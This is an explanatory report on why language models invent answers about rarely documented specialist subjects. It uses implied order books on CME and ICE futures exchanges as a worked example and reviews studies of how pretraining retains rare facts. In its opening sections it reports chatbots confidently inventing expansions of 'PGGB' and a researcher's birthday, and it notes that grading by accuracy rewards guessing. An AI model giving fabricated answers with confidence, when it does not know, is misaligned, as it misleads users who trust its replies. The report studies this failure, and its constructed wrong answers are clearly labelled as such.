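# Why language models invent answers about obscure specialist subjects, and how to detect it

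## What hallucination is, and the terms needed to discuss it

A language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and then produces new text. A hallucination is a plausible statement by the model that is false, or that has no support in the text the model learned from or the text a user gave it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. On 11 November 2025, they asked three popular chatbots, "What does PGGB stand for?" ChatGPT, running the model GPT-5, offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 named a "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" and described it as listed on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

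All three expansions are invented. The Production Guild of Great Britain, a membership organisation for people who work in film and television production, calls itself PGGB on its website, and Kalai and colleagues give that expansion in their paper. Geneticists use the same letters for the PanGenome Graph Builder. *Building pangenome graphs* (Garrison, Guarracino and colleagues, 2024) introduced this program, which combines many genomes into one graph without taking any single genome as the reference. A person who knew neither meaning would say so or ask which field the question came from. None of the chatbots did either of these things, although ChatGPT answered that the meaning depends on context before giving an invented one. Claude's answer is visibly wrong because the initials of the fund's name do not spell PGGB, and a fund that trades on a public exchange would not usually be called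 privately held.

Three single replies cannot show how often chatbots behave this way, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. According to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, which relays a report in *Nature*, researchers took 50 widely cited quirks of language models and gave the original prompts to 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Nearly half of the quirks had mostly disappeared in the newer models, and invented academic references had all but vanished. The analysis is a blog post and has not been peer reviewed. Models also still have large gaps in recall. Claude Fable 5.1, the most accurate model in the current ranking on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual recall across economically relevant fields, answers 68% of the questions correctly.

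### How a model arrives at an answer

Language models produce text by next-word prediction. Given the words so far, the model computes a probability for each word that could follow, selects one, appends it and starts again. (In practice the unit is a token, which is a word or a piece of a word.) The probability of a whole passage is the product of the single steps:

p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

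where the upright bar means "given". Suppose, with made-up numbers, that after "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on" a model assigns "September" a probability of 0.1, and that after "September" it assigns "10" a probability of 0.04. The date "September 10" then has a probability of 0.1 × 0.04, or 0.004. Every other date has a probability too, and the model can put any of them into an equally fluent sentence. Kalai is the first author of the paper with the PGGB test. In OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), he and his co-workers describe asking a widely used chatbot for his birthday and getting three different dates, all wrong. A request for the title of his doctoral dissertation brought three different titles, also all wrong.

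The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, developers repeatedly adjust the model to better predict the next word in a huge collection of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A model that has processed thousands of obituaries will continue "was born on" with a date. Nobody marks the sentences in the collection as true or false. As OpenAI explains, the model receives only examples of fluent language and has to approximate language as a whole from them.

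Post-training is the later part of training, which turns the next-word predictor into an assistant. Developers train the model on sample answers, collect human ratings of its replies, and reward replies that people prefer or that a program can verify, such as the answer to a sum. If raters prefer direct replies to rambling ones, post-training makes direct replies more probable. Developers also use post-training to reduce hallucination, although scoring replies by accuracy alone encourages guessing.

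Both stages change the model's parameters, also called weights, which are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Parametric knowledge is what a model can recall from its trained weights, without a web search or a supplied document. For example, a chatbot uses parametric knowledge when it gives Albert Einstein's birthday with search switched off. The model cannot look up the original texts in its weights, and Kalai and colleagues point out that a neural network is a less reliable source of publication titles than a database compiled from the same training data.

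How well a model recalls something depends heavily on how often the training text mentions it. The capital of France recurs constantly, while a private person's birthday may appear once, in an obituary. The long tail is the many subjects that each appear only a few times. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, describe the distribution as roughly a power law, in which a small fraction of facts occur very often and the majority rarely. They also warn that researchers share no single definition of the long tail. Some count mentions, and others look at which places and communities the text leaves out. Badhe and colleagues treat low frequency as necessary but not sufficient for belonging to the long tail, and sort the tail by language, culture, specialist domain and time, categories that overlap heavily.

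Abstention means declining to answer, saying "I don't know", or asking for more context. A chatbot that responded to the PGGB question with "In which field?" would be abstaining. Kalai and colleagues count an abstention as a valid response in their mathematics because it contains no falsehood. By that standard, a program that replied "I don't know" to everything would never hallucinate, but it would be useless. A low hallucination rate therefore means little without knowing how many questions the model answered.

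Calibration is agreement between a model's confidence and the share of its answers that are right. The model may state a confidence figure in words, or researchers may compute one from its word probabilities. Of 100 answers that a calibrated model gives with 70% confidence, about 70 are right. Kalai and colleagues compare this to weather forecasting, an example they take from the statistician A. P. Dawid. If a forecaster is calibrated, it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%. A calibrated model can still hallucinate. A model that answered every question wrongly, with zero confidence in each answer, would be perfectly calibrated.

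### Four kinds of wrong answer

Under a broad definition, any wrong answer from a chatbot is a hallucination, and people often use the word this way. But a model can go wrong in at least four ways, and a check that detects one may miss the others.

An invented fact is a specific claim that the model has no basis for. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for hallucination, gives the example of a request for information about Storyhouse, a nonexistent bookshop in Hong Kong. The training data cannot describe the shop, yet the model in the example replies that it is known for its unique collections of novels. Bang and colleagues call this extrinsic hallucination, meaning a statement that is inconsistent with the training data and that the user's own text can neither support nor refute. The three expansions of PGGB look like the same failure, except that real answers were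 public, so a model can invent a substitute for a fact even when that fact is on the public record.

An outdated fact is one that used to be true. Every model has a knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training text ends. In another example from Bang and colleagues, a model with a cutoff of September 2023 names Tokyo as host of the latest Summer Olympics, although Paris held the Games in 2024. Web search reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. *Think your AI chatbot is up to date?*, from Tom's Guide, compared three chatbots after Apple had announced the iPhone 18 Pro, and Claude still named the iPhone 17 series as the newest, even with search enabled. Readers can quickly check such answers against a recent source.

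In a reasoning error, the necessary facts are available but the conclusion does not follow from them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes a riddle, adapted from real AI responses, about something dark that lives up high until someone grinds it and stays dry until it drowns. The answer is a coffee bean. A system that replied without working through intermediate steps chose a sugar cube, and explained that a white cube looks dark once it is in the coffee. The riddle requires no obscure knowledge of coffee or sugar, and checking the clues one at a time is enough to expose the mistake.

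The remaining kind of failure is contradicting text that the user supplied. Bang and colleagues imagine a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars. Asked where the Games took place according to the document, the model gives the real location, Paris. They call this intrinsic hallucination. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term context inconsistency for cases in which a model relies on its parametric knowledge and disregards the supplied text. Similarly, if a user gives a chatbot an unusual contract and asks about its terms, the reply may describe the terms such contracts usually contain. The user can detect this error by checking the reply against the contract.

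This report is about the invented fact. Of the four, it is the hardest for a user to catch, because the user has no document to compare it with and it was never true in the past. If a model invents a rule and then applies it correctly, a check of the reasoning will find no error, even though the answer is wrong.

Researchers disagree about what counts as a hallucination. OpenAI defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements, which includes outdated facts. Bang and colleagues exclude outdated facts because the training data supported them. The two definitions also differ on lucky guesses. A model with no information about a person's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of guessing it. OpenAI's definition would treat a correct guess as a correct answer, but Bang and colleagues would have to call it a hallucination because the training data didn't support it. *A comprehensive taxonomy of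 hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) takes the number of overlapping classification schemes as a sign that the field is still settling its categories. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that the choice of definition determines what a test counts as a hallucination.

Lack of support is in principle a better criterion for hallucination than falsehood. A lucky guess deserves no more trust than an unlucky one, and the model will probably get the next question of the same kind wrong. But outsiders can seldom apply this criterion, since many developers disclose little about their training data. Bang and colleagues avoid this problem by asking about things that do not exist, and by drawing their other questions from Wikipedia, which they assume most advanced models have processed. Ordinary users can usually check only whether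 an answer is false.

### Rare names and specialist subjects

Rare names such as PGGB and Storyhouse give some warning, because they look unfamiliar and a reader can search for them. Specialist subjects often give no such warning, because their words may be among the most common in the training text. Yet practitioners may teach one another the rules, conventions and exceptions at work, or the only written source may be a single manual that hardly anyone quotes.

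Badhe and colleagues include this kind of knowledge in the specialist part of the long tail. Besides rare facts, they list sparsely documented procedural and tacit knowledge, such as diagnostic workflows, legal procedures and technical practices. In law, models that perform strongly on standardised bar examination questions frequently hallucinate about local statutes, the procedural rules of lower courts and seldom-cited cases. Reasoning from common patterns helps with the examination questions, but a local rule may not follow any pattern. In medicine, Badhe and colleagues cite MIMIC-RD, a study in which open-source models missed about 60% of the rare diseases in the sample, even though the prompt gave the relevant signs. This result is not direct evidence about the best commercial models, but it suggests that a good description of the case will not always make up for thin knowledge of the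 subject.

> **Constructed example (not the output of any model)**
>
> "In this court the defendant has 14 days to reply, not counting the day of service, with three more days if the papers came by post."

Every word in that sentence is ordinary. Many courts have a similar rule, so a model has plenty of material from which to build the sentence. Whether it is true of a particular court depends on a number, a convention for counting days and an exception for post, any of which may have been published only once. The survey of uncertainty methods distinguishes wrong entities from wrong relations between entities, and wrong relations are the greater worry in a specialist subject. A cautious reader could look up the court, the deadline and the postal rule, find that they all exist, and still not discover that the sentence connects them wrongly.

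The form of the answer also makes some inventions harder to spot. When a model is asked what PGGB stands for, it has to give the expansion at once, and the reader can check it four words later. An explanation of a specialised procedure can begin with several paragraphs of correct general background before giving the rule specific to that procedure in the same vocabulary and tone. Futures markets are a good example. "Order", "bid" and "spread" are everyday words in finance, but few people outside the trade have reason to write down how an exchange derives one order from several others.

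## Implied order books in futures markets as a worked example

A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something, such as corn or crude oil, at a fixed price for delivery in a stated month. Traders send orders to an exchange. For each instrument, the exchange keeps an order book, which lists the buy and sell orders that have not yet traded, sorted by price. A buy order in the book is a bid, a sell order is an offer (or ask), and any order waiting there is a resting order. Traders count quantities in contracts, or lots.

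An outright is a futures contract for a single delivery month, traded by itself. A calendar spread is a listed instrument for buying one delivery month and selling another, called the legs of the spread, at an agreed price difference. Someone who buys the September-December spread at 50 buys September, sells December, and pays 50 points more for September than they receive for December. The spread and each outright have their own order books, so even a market with two delivery months has three books.

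Resting orders in two of these books can together amount to an order in the third. An implied order is one that the exchange derives this way. Globex, the electronic trading system of the US exchange operator CME Group, creates two kinds. According to CME Group's technical documentation page *Implied Orders*, an "implied in" order appears in the spread book and comes from orders in the outright books. An "implied out" order appears in an outright book and comes from a spread order combined with an outright order in the other month.

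### How the prices and quantities arise

In CME's example of an implied-in order, one trader offers 10 September contracts at 9500 and another bids for 5 December contracts at 9450. A third trader who wants to buy the spread could buy September at 9500 and sell December at 9450. The difference is 50, so the two resting orders amount to an offer in the spread book:

implied spread offer = September offer − December bid = 9500 − 9450 = 50

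quantity = the smaller of 10 and 5 = 5

The quantity is 5 because each spread needs one contract from each month, and there are bids for only five December contracts at 9450. The other five September contracts remain on offer in their own book.

The reverse case uses invented figures and prices that move in steps of one point. Suppose that the spread book has an offer of 8 at 45 and the December book has an offer of 3 at 9452. A trader who wants September can buy the spread at 45, which leaves them with September bought and December sold. They then buy December at 9452 to cancel the sale, and are left with September alone:

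implied September offer = spread offer + December offer = 45 + 9452 = 9497

quantity = the smaller of 8 and 3 = 3

The same reasoning gives deeper price levels. If the December book also had an offer of 10 at 9453, the five spreads left over from the first step could combine with it to create an implied September offer of 5 at 9498, behind the 3 at 9497.

### When quantities can be added

Without that extra December order, the invented market contains two orders, one for 8 spreads and one for 3 December contracts. Adding up the outright contracts on offer gives 3 in December and 3 in September, or 6 in total, but both figures depend on the same December order. If a buyer takes the December contracts, the implied September offer disappears. If a buyer takes the September contracts instead, the December offer disappears and the spread offer shrinks from 8 to 5. The December trader sells 3 contracts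 in either case. According to the examples page of CME Group's *Implied Orders*, the exchange creates implied orders in all of these markets at the same time without the risk that a trader's order fills twice or that one leg of a spread trades without the other.

Adding the ordinary and implied quantities is correct within a single instrument, because they come from different orders. An example in CME Group's *MDP 3.0*, the documentation for the exchange's market data feed, has 40 contracts on offer at 9428.00 in the ordinary book and another 40 at the same price in the implied book, so the combined book shows 80.

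This sum needs a correction for Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), the other large exchange operator in this example, because ICE's standard outright feed can already include some implied quantity. Mercuriali's *Measuring ICE futures liquidity beyond the lit book* describes how the data company BMLL rebuilds the book for cotton futures by subtracting the quantity marked as implied from the standard feed, then adding the complete implied quantity once. An answer that warns about "double counting" could therefore be referring to either of two problems that need different remedies.

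### What reconstruction means

An analyst reconstructs an implied order book by recomputing the implied prices and sizes from recorded outright and spread books. An exchange's feed sends instructions to add a price, change a quantity or delete a price, rather than a complete book after each event. The analyst replays these instructions in sequence to restore every outright and spread book at a given moment, then works out which combinations of orders produce an implied order in the instrument of interest. An implied September offer might come through December or any other month with a listed spread against September, so the analyst calculates each route and keeps the best prices.

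Merging the implied orders that an exchange has already published is simpler than recomputing them. Ma, Serra and colleagues (2026) did this for corn, soybean, cattle and hog futures at CME in *One contract, two deals*. They point out that exchanges send the outright and implied books separately, so traders have to combine them on their own computers, which takes processing power and paid data subscriptions. Recomputing the implied orders is necessary when the published data are incomplete, and it is also a way to test whether a description of the market is right.

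The implied part of the book is often large. Ma and colleagues found that implied orders supplied 16–18% of the quantity at the best prices in the most heavily traded month, 51–52% in the following month and 69–72% in more distant months of corn and soybeans. In cotton, Mercuriali tested whether a trader could buy 25 contracts for July delivery within ten price steps of the best offer, using three days in April 2026 when many traders were moving from May to July contracts. The standard feed showed enough orders to do this in 66% of the sampled minutes, compared with 99% when all implied orders were included. BMLL sells the data behind this comparison, so it has an interest in the result, but the size of the gap is consistent with Ma and colleagues' findings.

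Timing can make a correct reconstruction look wrong. According to the page on implied books in CME Group's *MDP 3.0*, implied changes are the last updates of an event and may arrive in a later data packet than the order that caused them. An analyst who compares the books between the two packets will see a mismatch that disappears once the later packet is applied.

### Rules that only the documentation gives

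The price and size of an implied order can be calculated, but whether the exchange displays the order and when it trades depend on the exchange's rules. CME publishes its rules on technical pages, most of which have a 2024 copyright notice and no revision date. A CME Group article on spreads between different products repeats several of these rules and has a 2026 copyright notice.

CME publishes two levels of implied prices on each side of the book. If a reconstruction finds five levels of implied September offers, only the first two can be checked against the feed. According to ICE (2025), its standard feed carries an implied price only when that price is the best in the market, and only for certain delivery months. For Brent crude oil, ICE calculates implied prices for the nearest 12 months and for each June and December within five years. The standard feed covers the nearest three months,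 and separate "Full Implied" channels cover the wider range.

The order-by-order feeds, which show each resting order separately instead of one total per price, also differ. CME Group's *MDP 3.0* states that CME's feed omits implied orders. ICE's feed includes them and flags them as implied, according to OnixS's *ICE iMpact Multicast Price Feed Handler C++ library 8.20.0*, the manual for a program that reads ICE's data.

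Implied quantity in CME's futures markets has no time priority. Even where CME otherwise matches orders at the same price first-in, first-out, ordinary orders trade before implied ones that arrived earlier. ICE also ranks implied prices below outright orders at the same price. When several implied orders compete, CME applies a list of tie-breakers. An earlier version of CME Group's *Futures Implied Order Matching Priority* works through a case in which two combinations, one using a calendar spread and the other a spread against Brent crude, both produce a bid of 9020 for December crude oil. An incoming sell order for one contract trades with the calendar spread combination, because CME assigns calendar spreads a priority value of 10 and spreads between commodities a value of 40. If those values had been equal, CME would have compared expiry dates and the number of legs, and finally the instrument's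 identification number.

Some markets do not use first-in, first-out matching. In a pro-rata market, the exchange divides an incoming order among the resting orders in proportion to their size. In an example from CME Group's *CME Globex Matching Algorithms*, a spread and an outright together supply 10% of the available volume, so they receive 10% of the incoming quantity during the pro-rata step.

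Implied bids do not trade against implied offers at CME. Suppose a September book contains an implied bid at 9498 and an implied offer at 9497. Two ordinary orders at those prices would trade at once, because the buyer is willing to pay more than the seller is asking, but the implied orders remain unmatched. CME stops publishing the implied bid but continues to calculate it, and an ordinary sell order can still trade with it. ICE's questions and answers contain no rule on this, so the CME rule can't be assumed to apply at ICE without asking.

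That withheld bid is one example of liquidity that CME calculates but does not publish. Another comes from spreads that use more than one contract in a leg, such as a butterfly, a three-month spread that trades two contracts in the middle month for every one on either side. CME Group's *Implied Intercommodity Ratio Spreads* gives a numerical example for the spread between heating oil and crude oil, with a heating oil bid at 14890 and a spread offer at 105. Heating oil trades by the gallon and a barrel holds 42 gallons, so the implied crude bid is 14890 × 42 ÷ 100 − 105 = 6148.8, which CME rounds down to 6148. A seller can trade at that price although no such bid appears in the feed. A reconstructed order book can therefore be correct even if it contains orders that are missing from the published data.

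ICE's system also derives implied prices from other implied prices. ICE's example starts with a September bid at 75.90, an October offer at 76.83 and a bid of −0.52 for the October-November spread. The October offer and the spread bid imply a November offer at 77.35. That offer and the September bid then imply a bid of −1.45 for the September-November spread. A program that calculates only one round of implied prices will miss that bid. ICE repeats the calculation until it finds the best price, and one trade can set off trades in five or more outright markets.

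The rules also change. Ma and colleagues report that CME periodically switched off implied orders in corn futures in 2010 after complaints from floor traders. So an accurate account of today's rules could give the wrong result for corn data from that year.

### Derivable and documented claims

An answer about implied order books will contain both derivable claims, which follow from the definition of the instruments and simple arithmetic, and documented claims, which record the exchange's choices and have to be read or heard from someone who knows. You can tell them apart by checking whether the claim could be false without contradicting anything else about the market. If the implied September offer in the invented example were 8 instead of 3, someone who bought all 8 would be left short five December contracts, with no offer at 9452 from which to buy them back. But CME could publish three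 implied levels instead of two without anything else about the market having to change.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The implied spread offer is the September offer minus the December bid | Derivable from what a buyer of the spread has to trade |
| The implied quantity is the smaller of the two source quantities | Derivable if each leg has one contract |
| One December order can support implied orders in several books | Derivable |
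| Implied bids round down to a valid price and implied offers round up | Derivable, because the opposite would promise a price that the source orders cannot supply |
| The spread trader receives the benefit of the rounding | Documented |
| CME publishes two implied levels | Documented |
| Ordinary orders trade before implied orders at the same price | Documented, with a different procedure in pro-rata markets |
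| Implied bids do not trade against implied offers | Documented for CME |
| Some implied orders can trade without appearing in the feed | Documented |
| ICE derives implied prices from other implied prices | Documented |

The two rows on rounding show how close the categories can be. CME Group gives the example of a spread between two interest-rate futures in which the outright prices imply a bid of −2.17125. The spread trades in steps of 0.01, so the screen shows −2.18. Anyone could work out the direction of rounding, because a bid of −2.17 would be higher than the outright prices support. But general principles don't determine who gains the difference between −2.18 and −2.17125, which CME gives to the incoming seller of the spread.

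Even the claims a model can derive depend on how the exchange quotes the spread. CME quotes spreads between Treasury futures as changes since the previous day's settlement prices, so subtracting one outright price from the other gives the wrong number. A model that can reliably do the arithmetic of calendar spreads could make this mistake without an error in its reasoning.

### A constructed answer with three errors

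The following answer uses the invented figures from above.

> **Constructed example (not the output of any model)**
>
> "A September-December spread offer of 8 at 45 and a December offer of 3 at 9452 imply a September offer at 9497. Since both orders contribute liquidity, the implied quantity is 11. CME Globex places the implied order in the September queue by the arrival time of the later source order. The exchange publishes the ten best implied prices on each side of the book."

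The opening sentence is correct, and it contains the only calculation that most readers would think of checking.

The quantity should be 3, because each September contract needs one spread and one December contract. The answer instead adds 8 and 3. The quantity is a derivable claim, so a reader without access to exchange documents can find the error by working through the purchase of a fourth contract.

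The sentence about the queue is wrong because implied quantity in CME futures has no time priority. Under first-in, first-out matching, an ordinary September offer at 9497 trades before the implied one even if it arrived after both source orders. An exchange designer might well choose the invented rule, since the implied order could not have existed before the later source order arrived.

CME publishes two implied levels, not ten, and leaves out some implied orders. A programmer who believed the answer would look for eight levels that the feed never contains and might conclude that the recording was faulty. A page of CME's documentation is enough to correct the last two errors, and recorded trades can also be used to check the queue rule.

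### What has been written on the subject

Public text on implied orders is scattered, and much of it is hard to use. The exchanges' own pages are the main source. ICE publishes questions and answers and links to a spreadsheet that contains its algorithm for three delivery months. Among the patents, *Implied market trading system* describes how a system derives implied orders from the "real" orders that traders enter, and *Generating implied orders based on electronic requests for quotes* lists a 12-page CME overview from 2007 among its references. However, patents describe inventions, so they are poor evidence of the rules that an exchange applies today.

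Academic work on implied orders is sparse. Ma and colleagues name three earlier studies as examples, and they follow Arzandeh and Frank (2019) in how they build combined books. That paper, *Price Discovery in Agricultural Futures Markets*, studies the information in orders beyond the best bid and offer. Traders also discuss implied orders in forums. In one thread, *How does CME do Pro-Rata in the Spread but do FIFO*, Deen (2018) asks how CME can use one matching method in the spread and another in the outright when implied orders connect the two. Forum threads give a model a mixture of questions, guesses and answers in similar language.

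Old versions of exchange documents remain online alongside new ones. A copy of ICE (2018) on a test website gives the range of implied Brent prices as the nearest nine months plus all Junes and Decembers. The January 2025 version gives the range as 12 months, with a five-year limit. Both documents look official, and only the date at the foot of the page shows which is newer.

Some of the reliable sources confuse bids with offers. CME Group introduces its example of an implied-out order as a bid and then works out an offer. Ma and colleagues write that a May-July spread bid of $0.25 and a May offer of $4.25 can generate a July bid of $4. The price is right, but the order is an offer. The spread bidder wants to buy May and sell July, so after buying from the May seller, the bidder still has to sell July. ICE's October-November example has the same structure and correctly gives an offer. Even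 specialists can easily make this mistake, and because so few texts cover the subject, each mistake makes up a larger part of what a model can learn from.

A further difficulty is that "implied" has more than one meaning. *Stochastic Price Dynamics Implied By the Limit Order Book* (2011) concerns futures on the German DAX share index, discusses what recorded order books can and cannot reveal, and contains nearly every word one would search for. But "implied" in its title means that price movements can be inferred from the book, not that an exchange derives orders from other orders.

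None of the documents described here tests a language model on implied order books. The constructed answer illustrates mistakes that are easy to make, but it doesn't show how often real models make them.

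## What a model retains of material that is rarely published

CME's rules for implied orders appear on a few technical pages and in scattered forum threads. A model can be pretrained on all of them, learn to write fluently about implied orders, and still be unable to say how many implied price levels CME publishes. This is mainly because such a rule occurs only a handful of times in the training text.

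### How repetition stores a fact

Pretraining consists of a vast number of small corrections. A training program compares the model's next-word probabilities with the words that actually follow, then adjusts the weights slightly to make those words more probable. Suppose a model reaches the phrase "the number of implied levels is" and gives "ten" a probability of 15% and "two" 2%. The page continues with "two", so the correction might raise "two" to 3%. "Ten" is still more probable, and training moves on to a passage about something else.

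*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024) found that each encounter with a fact raises its probability a little, and that later forgetting reduces the gain. Forgetting follows a power law in the number of training steps, so it is fast at first and then slows. A fact that recurs often can gain more from each encounter than it has lost since the last one, whereas a fact on a single page gains once and then declines over a long period.

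According to Badhe and colleagues, the expected correction a fact makes to the model's weights is proportional to its frequency in the training text. If one rule appears a thousand times as often as another, it contributes a thousand times as much to the average training step, and corrections from common material can overwrite what the model learned from the rare rule.

Models retain the vocabulary and form of a rare subject better, because other subjects share them. Every page about markets trains the model to use "bid", "offer" and "priority" in the right places. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, found that small models trained on biographies of invented people learned general patterns before individual facts. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer, and no attribute could be worked out from the others. The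 models first learned how common each value was. With 200 equally common birthplaces, for example, a model at this stage would give each one a probability of 1 in 200, whoever the biography was about. Performance stayed at this level for a long time before the models began to connect individual people with their birthplaces.

This plateau lasted longer when there were more people and each one therefore appeared less often. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that a model may need several biographies of the same person before it can detect that the details belong to that person. They also found that, during the plateau, the network developed its mechanism for carrying information from a name to the answer. Attention patterns determine which earlier words affect the next prediction. When the researchers gave a new model the attention patterns of one that had passed the plateau, the plateau disappeared.

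A large commercial model has long since developed such a mechanism from more common material. On a rare subject, however, it can be in a similar position to the small models on the plateau, able to predict what kind of detail belongs in the sentence but not the specific detail. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives an example from Hackergame, an annual computer security contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o could confirm that the contest existed but made up the names of its challenges. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real titles from the 2023 contest. By April 2026, several models could name challenges from consecutive years. These are one researcher's informal tests, but they show models acquiring the outline of a subject before its details.

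### How much a model can store

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured the effect of repetition in bits. They also used biographies of invented people, because random attributes allowed them to calculate exactly how much information the text contained. A birth date in their data has 12 × 28 × 200 = 67,200 possible values, and specifying one of them takes log₂ 67,200, or about 16 bits. Each person's attributes add up to 47.6 bits. After training, they estimated the number of bits a model had learned from the accuracy of its predictions:

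capacity ratio = bits of knowledge learned ÷ number of parameters

Models of 1 million to 500 million parameters stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and at most about 1 bit after 100 exposures. An exposure is one statement of the fact in any wording, so a single pass through a large web collection might expose a model to the name of the United States capital a million times.

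In those experiments, the training text contained only the facts to be learned. Allen-Zhu and Li then made these facts one-eighth of the text and filled the other seven-eighths with different biographies:

| Exposures to each useful fact | Rest of the training text | Useful knowledge stored, relative to 100 exposures with no other text |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Biographies of 100 million people | As little as one-twentieth |
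| 300 | Same | One-third |
| 600 | Same | Two-thirds |
| 1,000 | Same | About three-quarters |
| 100 | Biographies of 1,000 people, repeated many times | Unchanged |
| 100 | Biographies of 100 million people, with a marker before each useful text | One-half |
| 300 | Same, with the marker | Unchanged |

The amount of other text made no difference when it kept repeating the same facts. Other text greatly reduced what the model retained when it contained a great many facts that each appeared rarely, which is probably closer to what the web is like. The marker works like a website's name at the top of a page, and helps because the model learns from it which kind of text is worth storing.

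Varied wording also matters. In earlier work, Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model trained on only one fixed biography per person could memorise the text but answer almost no questions about it. Copies of an exchange manual on several websites may have the same weakness, since they add exposures without new wordings.

A model probably fails to retain an exchange's rules because it sees them too few times, not because it lacks capacity. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the contents of English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. In their experiments, models saw each useful fact at least 100 times, which is probably far more often than a model sees a seldom-quoted rule. The results come from small models and artificial text, so the exact ratios may not carry over to a commercial model.

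### The first studies of real training text

Nobody has a list of all the facts in a web collection, so Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, estimated indirectly how often a fact appeared in the training data. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence, using a program that identified people, places and other entities in 2.1 terabytes of text. When they checked 300 of the matching documents by hand, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant, so the counts overstate the number of useful documents.

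Accuracy rose steadily with the count. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were about 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. Counts of documents that mentioned only Dante or only Florence predicted accuracy less well, and they did not predict it at all for pairs that appeared together in fewer than five documents. A subject such as implied orders can therefore be rare even though its words are common, if those words seldom appear together.

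There is good evidence that models do worse on rare questions because they saw few relevant documents in training, and not because the questions are harder. Kandpal and colleagues found that people who had the relevant text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest documents. They also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters, removed the relevant documents for a sample of questions, and trained another model on what was left. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, but hardly changed on questions that had had few, because the first model had already answered most of those wrongly.

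*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) tested ten models on PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions generated from database entries using templates, and measured each subject's popularity by its Wikipedia page views. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, GPT-Neo models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and the much larger GPT-3 scored 19%. Larger models improved mainly on popular subjects. *Head-to-Tail* (2023) reports that GPT-4's accuracy also declined from popular to obscure subjects. GPT-4 answered only 16% of questions correctly about even the best-known entities in the academic category.

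Kandpal and colleagues were slightly more optimistic about size. They found that accuracy on rare questions rose in proportion to the logarithm of the parameter count, and extended that trend to estimate the size needed for human performance. In their introduction, they give a quadrillion parameters (10¹⁵) for competitive accuracy, but in a later section they say BLOOM would need more than a quintillion (10¹⁸) to match people or a strong specialised system. Both figures are far larger than any model in their study.

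### What larger models have changed

Recent models know much more, but size still matters roughly as Kandpal and colleagues described. Li tested 201 models on 1,311 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Across 93 open models of known size, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the average score. The gain was about 30 points at the fourth level but only 2 at the rarest. Among open models of the same size, newer ones were not measurably better. Developers have made small models better at reasoning, but Li argues that an arbitrary fact, such as the year a contest began, still takes up as much space in a model as before.

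The best models correctly answered about 22–28% of the rarest questions, and Li acknowledges that some of those answers may be lucky guesses. The scores are low partly because Li set the boundary of the rarest level at what Gemini 3.1 Pro could not answer. Another model graded the replies. "I don't know" scored zero, the same as a wrong answer, so cautious models appear to know less than they do.

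A wrong answer also doesn't prove that the fact is missing from the weights. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested storage and recall separately, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave a model the original passage up to the point where the fact appears, then asked it either to continue the passage or to answer a question about the fact. To test recall, they asked four questions without the passage, in different wordings and in both directions. For example, a model might store the fact that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club but fail to answer which famous band played its first gig there.

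GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts tested, but could not recall 25–33% of them without reasoning first. The gap between the most and least popular facts was only a few percentage points in storage, but often more than 25 in recall. Reasoning first let models recall 40–65% of the facts that they had stored but could not recall directly.

Part of this gap arises because a fact counted as stored if the model passed either of the two storage tests, but as known only if it passed all four recall tests. Even so, the result changes the explanation for many errors about obscure people and places. It is less clear how far the result applies to an exchange's rules. Calderon and colleagues chose Wikipedia because developers are likely to give it priority in training, and a page of market documentation has no such advantage. In Li's tests, reasoning before answering helped most at the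 middle levels of obscurity and not at all with the rarest facts, as one would expect if many of those facts had never been stored.

### Facts and procedures

A model can perform a calculation it has never encountered. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) investigated where this ability comes from in two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They took 5 million documents from the training text and estimated how each one affected the models' answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. Measuring this directly would require retraining the models without each document, which is impractical for millions of documents, so they used influence functions to approximate the effect. An influence of 1 means the document raises the logarithm of an answer's probability by 1, which multiplies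 the probability by about 2.7.

For factual questions, the models relied on largely different documents for each question. The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For mathematical questions, the answer almost never appeared in those documents. A document that helped with one calculation tended to help with others of the same kind that used different numbers. Many of the influential documents explained a method or contained computer code that carried it out.

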